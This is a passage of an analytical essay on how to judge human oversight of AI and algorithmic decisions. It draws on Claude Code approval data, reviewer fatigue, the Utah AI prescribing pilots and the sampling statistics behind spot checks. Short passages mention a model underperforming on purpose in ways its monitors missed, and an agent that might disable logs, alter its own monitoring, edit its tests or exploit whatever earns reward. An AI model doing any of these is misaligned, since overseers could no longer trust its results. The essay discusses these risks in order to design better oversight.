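Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence on whether these approvals work. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command. An earlier figure in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* was 93%. Anthropic also measured the catch rate, which is more informative. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program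 that blocks actions it considers harmful. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both before a command ran would have caught 89.6%, or six more commands out of 1,053 than the classifier alone. The testers were less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than those it caught (about 15%).

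Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but so would differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command and those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on code they cared about. A more serious problem for comparing the two safeguards is that Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands each blocked, so we have no false reversal rate and can't apply the break-even condition. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less.

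Anthropic's data from real work are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 classifier sessions, the published percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the classifier, reversing the apparent advantage.

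In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had already stopped approving every command. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

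People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, as they shifted from approving actions beforehand toward stepping in while the agent worked. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest stretches of independent work passed 40 minutes. The product originally asked for approval by default, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting their settings, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text. More interruptions could mean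 that experienced users notice more mistakes, or that they leave more mistakes to be stopped later. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

Reviews of finished code seem to become more lenient too. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. This suggests weaker review but doesn't prove it, because better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments. The essay also cites the DORA programme's research on software teams, which found that approval by an outside board delayed changes without making them fail less often.

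People may do better when they review something larger than a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A user may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the related changes together. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, but approving a good plan protects people only if the agent then follows it.

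Watching an agent's work can also miss a problem that shows up in its results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that comparing a model's results on matched tasks revealed underperformance that the company's monitors had mostly missed.

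## Arguments for judging oversight by process, by outcome or by both

People who agree on all the evidence about human reviewers can still disagree about how to judge them. Someone who thinks the state owes a tenant a human decision will want an official to take part even if the official never corrects an error, while someone who cares only about how many tenants wrongly lose their benefits will remove the official once the machine makes fewer of those mistakes alone.

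### Human judgment as a matter of dignity

The argument that procedure matters for people's dignity is older than AI. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, the Court weighed what the claimant stood to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce errors, and how much it would burden the government. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected that under this test a hearing matters only because it prevents errors. In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), he argued that procedure also affects people's self-respect. A claimant who can't take part in a decision or understand it therefore has a fair complaint even if the decision is correct.

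In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that a killing in war is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, and that a machine can't do this for them. He concluded that armed forces may not hand over the decision, even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes.

That conclusion is hard to accept if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose that ten civilians would die in a campaign if people approved every strike, and eight if a machine decided alone. Villagers who don't know which of them would die have good reason to prefer the machine. Asaro's position implies that nobody may trade away a person's right not to be killed arbitrarily. Villagers might still want a person involved because a faster process can lead to more strikes, and in Somalia the number of strikes accounted for most of the extra deaths.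 But this argument is about results, and it supports any other limit on the number of strikes equally well.

The dignity argument is easier to accept in welfare decisions, but it gives little support to approval by an official who never speaks to the tenant. If dignity is the reason for having a reviewer, an inspector should check whether the tenant received reasons for the decision and could speak to someone with the power to change it, which a log of approvals does not show.

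### Keeping someone responsible

Another argument for process is that people must stay in control of a system so that somebody is responsible for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second is that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

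A benefits system fails the tracking condition if it stops a claimant's payments because of a wage record for someone else with the same name, since nobody at the agency wants that. It fails the tracing condition if the developers understand only the software and the officials understand only the law. Having an official approve each decision would fix neither problem. A system without a reviewer could also meet both conditions, so the theory is a better guide to how an organisation should divide knowledge and authority than to whether someone should approve each decision.

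An approval step can even put the responsibility in the wrong place. M.C. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish (2019) described this pattern in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

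In Green's example from Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, a detective who cleared 90% of the wrong matches and kept every right one would still have about ten wrong suspects for every four right ones.

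The Uber driver was watching television, and the detective could have investigated further, so both were partly at fault. But the people who chose the system can still be more responsible. They can also promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to the human reviewer when it is criticized. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limitations, called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

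To assign responsibility, investigators still have to know what people did and knew, which they can't learn from a count of the harm. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions before an attack is not by itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Investigators therefore need records of who checked what, so even someone who judges oversight entirely by results has a reason to require them.

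### Harm that cannot be undone

Judging the oversight of air strikes by outcome means waiting until people have died, and those deaths can't be reversed the way an agency can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that steps that slow down an attack should not count as inefficiency, because they give people time for verification, doubt and legal assessment. They cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and hope eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If a proper review took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets an hour would require more than 330 reviewers working at once.

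Some people reply that AI may still be preferable if it makes fewer errors than humans. Woodcock and Dorsey object that people and AI produce the result together in practice, so comparing AI with an unaided human is a mistake. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that human involvement adds protection.

In the break-even condition, irreversibility increases the weight *w* of a wrongful harm, so review is worthwhile even with a modest catch rate. But if reviewers catch nothing, no weight is large enough to justify review. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may have a stroke while waiting for a doctor to approve more. The irreversibility argument is therefore most convincing when waiting does little damage and acting can't be undone. A missile strike on a building that has been on a target list for years usually meets both conditions,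 but renewing a long-standing prescription often doesn't.

### The case for judging by results

The main argument for judging oversight by outcome is that people have to live with the results of a decision, whatever procedure produced it. A reviewer's signature doesn't help a family that wrongly loses its income, and an organisation can produce signatures with very little effort, as Cigna's doctors did when they denied claims in batches. Judging by results also lets an agency replace a poor safeguard with a better one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision and suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be preferable.

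Outcome standards can miss harm that is delayed or unseen. Someone wrongly refused a disability benefit may fall into debt and become ill years later, and nobody may connect the illness with the refusal. An evaluator can reduce this problem by following a random sample of people through records that the agency doesn't control. The Colorado child-protection trial used hospital records in a similar way. Until such results arrive, the evaluator has to judge oversight partly by whether the process seems sound.

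Organisations can also improve a measure without improving anything else. Suppose a regulator judges an agency by how many appeals against it succeed. The agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 200 of them appeal and win. If it makes the appeal form so long that only 100 of them appeal, its recorded errors fall by half, although it has wrongly refused just as many people. The regulator could instead have outsiders re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. This is much harder to manipulate, though the agency might still influence what goes into the files.

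Safeguards against rare catastrophes are harder to judge by results. Suppose that without a safeguard, a disaster would happen on average once in 50 years. An agency that removed the safeguard would have an 82% chance of seeing no disaster in the next ten years, and might conclude that the safeguard had been useless. Drills, near misses and planted errors provide earlier evidence, so an agency can judge by results without waiting for deaths. But a drill tests only the failures that somebody has thought of, which is a good reason to keep some safeguards whose benefits nobody has measured.

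People also disagree about who should count the harm and whose harm counts. The military and Airwars give very different counts of civilian deaths from the same campaign in Somalia. Independent counting would help with that disagreement, but it can't settle how to weigh one person's harm against another's. For example, a social media platform that removes fewer posts treats fewer users unfairly by removing their posts, but it may leave more abuse online. The agency or company usually chooses the weight *w* itself, often without saying so. An outcome standard therefore needs a fair process for choosing its weights, and the people who would bear the harm should take part in it.

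The two kinds of standard can be used together. Mashaw, who later defended procedure on grounds of dignity, argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings do too little to make welfare decisions accurate, and that agencies also need systematic quality control. A tenant can have a right to be heard and also be protected by regular checks on the agency's error rate.

### Evidence before adoption

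Green's proposal, *institutional oversight*, requires evidence about results before an agency may adopt a system. The agency must first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy wouldn't remove the injustice. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how trustworthy it has proved for the task and how much discretion the decision requires.

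| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they are able to. Green suggests testing this in experiments with lay people, then with the professionals who would use the system, and continuing to monitor it after adoption. The agency must publish its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency uses the algorithm. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology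 they want to use. The city council must discuss the report in public before approving or rejecting the request.

Requiring proof that a system works before adopting it puts the burden on the people who choose the system, which makes it harder for them to blame a reviewer later. The main drawback is that officials who work without an algorithm don't have to pass the same test, although they make mistakes too. In Colorado, children came to less harm when social workers could see a risk score. That evidence came from using the score with real families, so a county that required such proof before letting the score inform real decisions could never have obtained it. A small randomised pilot would be a sensible stage between Green's experiments and full adoption.

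Public approval may not protect the affected people either. Families under investigation for child abuse are a small and unpopular group, and a council could approve a system that treats them badly because most voters don't expect to encounter it. Green also points out that effective human review could make an unjust system harder to oppose. A surveillance system that never misidentifies anyone would pass a test based on error rates, but some people would object to it even more than to one that makes mistakes.

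### Pausing after grave harm

Other proposals concern what should happen after a system contributes to a disaster. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson calls on Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the relevant AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and the approval process, and a public explanation of its role. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence the choice of targets, but wouldn't require a pause.

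Hudson compares the rule to an *error budget* in software engineering, where a team agrees on how much failure is acceptable and stops releasing new versions when failures exceed that level. But the stop rule seems to differ, since a single incident could trigger it. If each strike had a 0.5% chance of causing grave civilian harm, the chance of at least one such incident in 1,000 strikes would be over 99%. The rule would then eventually pause any widely used system, even one that harmed fewer civilians than the alternative.

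This is less of a problem if the pause is used to look for a cause rather than to judge the system. One strike is weak evidence of a system's average error rate, but it can reveal a fault that affects many other targets, such as a database full of old entries. A stronger objection is that the military could continue the same strikes with slower or less accurate methods, so the pause may have to cover the type of strike as well as the software to protect civilians. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether evidence is credible, because an attacker has reason to doubt it and an enemy may have reason to invent it.

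### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a gradual move from having physicians approve every AI prescription to having them check samples. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload facial photographs, and the system refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, physicians will review prescriptions for roughly the next 500 patients after the AI has issued them, though Sunil says this stage covers the first 500 prescriptions. After that, physicians will check only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI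 pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This makes it harder for Nolla to use the reviewing physician as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the system's failures. But liability protects patients only if somebody traces the harm back to the prescription.

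An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it is to decide when to loosen review. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to handle prescription renewals for about 190 common medicines. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they are sent and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The main benchmarks in the first stage are how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Doctronic must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which [it] becomes aware".

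Reducing physicians' role once they agree with an AI often enough is risky, because a physician who approved everything without reading it would produce perfect agreement and so hasten the point at which nobody reviews most cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in its first five months. The other 9% could be dangerous mistakes that physicians caught or sound recommendations that they wrongly rejected. A second physician who judged the same cases without seeing either answer could help to distinguish the two, and would also show whether the first physician had been paying attention.

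In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every refill and the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". That reply used a step in the process as evidence of safety. After about three months, no one had reported a serious incident, but the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

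To judge the pilots by results, Utah would need to know how similar patients fare without them. Some would see a doctor, but others would go without treatment, so an AI that makes a few more mistakes than a doctor might still improve health overall. Neither agreement describes a comparison group. Randomly offering the service to some applicants a few months before others would create one.

### What a clean sample can show

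Suppose a physician checks 300 of an AI's prescriptions and finds no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The check therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1% with 95% confidence. When *n* cases show no serious harm, the highest rate that can't be ruled out at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

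| Cases checked, with no serious harm found | Highest plausible rate of harm | Patients harmed per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They also assume that the physician recognises every harmful prescription. If the physician catches only 30% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a harm rate of 3.3%. For a mild acne cream, a limit of 1% on serious harm might be tolerable as long as doctors keep monitoring. For blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list, the same limit would be alarming.

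Suppose a renewal service later makes 10,000 decisions a month, ten of them seriously harmful. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful decision in any month. After six months the chance is 95%, but by then the service has made 60 harmful decisions. If physicians recognise only 30% of the harmful decisions they review, the chance that they have noticed at least one by then is about 60%. Reviewing high-risk drugs more heavily, and following up patients who go to hospital, would find problems sooner than a uniform sample of the same size.

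Reviewing a sample of cases mainly protects future patients, because a doctor who reads 5% of the cases can't help a patient in the other 95%. Sampling therefore suits decisions where any harm would be small or reversible, provided that patients can also ask for a review themselves. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point.

### Choosing a standard for AI alignment

A developer of AI agents must similarly choose which actions need prior approval. Deleting the only copy of a company's customer records should need it, and so should sending a large payment to a stranger. The developer can judge most changes to a test copy of a program by their results, because the user can run the program and undo the changes. The same command may need approval in one system but not in another. Deletion, for example, doesn't need approval each time if deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days.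 Making an action reversible in this way is often a better safeguard than asking a tired user to approve it.

Actions that affect the evidence used to judge an agent's results need prior approval, even if they look harmless. If an agent switches off a log, changes its own monitoring or edits the tests that measure its work, later results may look good because nobody can see what went wrong. Judging by outcome works only if that evidence is intact. Someone other than the agent and its immediate user should approve such changes, since a user who wants to finish a task may find the monitoring inconvenient.

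Prior approval should be rare enough for people to take it seriously. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and only two of the actions are irreversible, asking only about those two would let the user spend several minutes on each. The developer would still have to plant errors to test whether the user caught more of them, and check whether the agent correctly identified the irreversible actions.

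Training can teach a model to exploit whatever earns reward, whether approval or a measured result, and methods such as MONA remove only some of the incentive. A developer can also keep some measures of results out of training and use them only for checking. If the developer then keeps adjusting the training until those measures improve, the separation is lost, because the model is being trained on them indirectly.

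The user's approval is also a poor guide to what other people want. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to answer tenants' requests for repairs. The landlord may approve every refusal and be pleased with the savings, while the tenants live with damp walls. Training the agent on the landlord's approval would then reward it for treating tenants badly.

The Utah pilots suggest some ways to involve other people in judging. Doctronic has to mark its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can send any of them to a physician. The company must also tell users how to complain to the state. Similarly, a landlord's agent could identify itself as AI to tenants and let them refer a refusal to a person. A panel that included tenants could re-examine a random sample of refusals, including some that nobody had disputed, and help decide how to weigh leaving a family without heating against making an unnecessary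 call-out. Neither the landlord nor the developer should choose the panel's members.

Affected people and independent experts can also take part before a system is released, though their influence may be small. Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the launch, and its chair, Alan Smith, said members were told they had no say, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. State officials say they included board members in planning the acne pilot. Doctors can judge medical risk better than most patients, but they can't speak for patients on some questions, such as how much risk is worth taking for quicker treatment.

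A panel of tenants can't represent everyone a more powerful AI system might harm. A large cyberattack or a failure that spreads across many companies could affect nearly everybody, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. Green's public review was designed for government agencies, but it could be adapted by requiring a public body to examine evidence that the planned oversight works before a developer releases such a system. The body would have to rely on tests and near misses, because waiting for an actual failure could allow too much harm.
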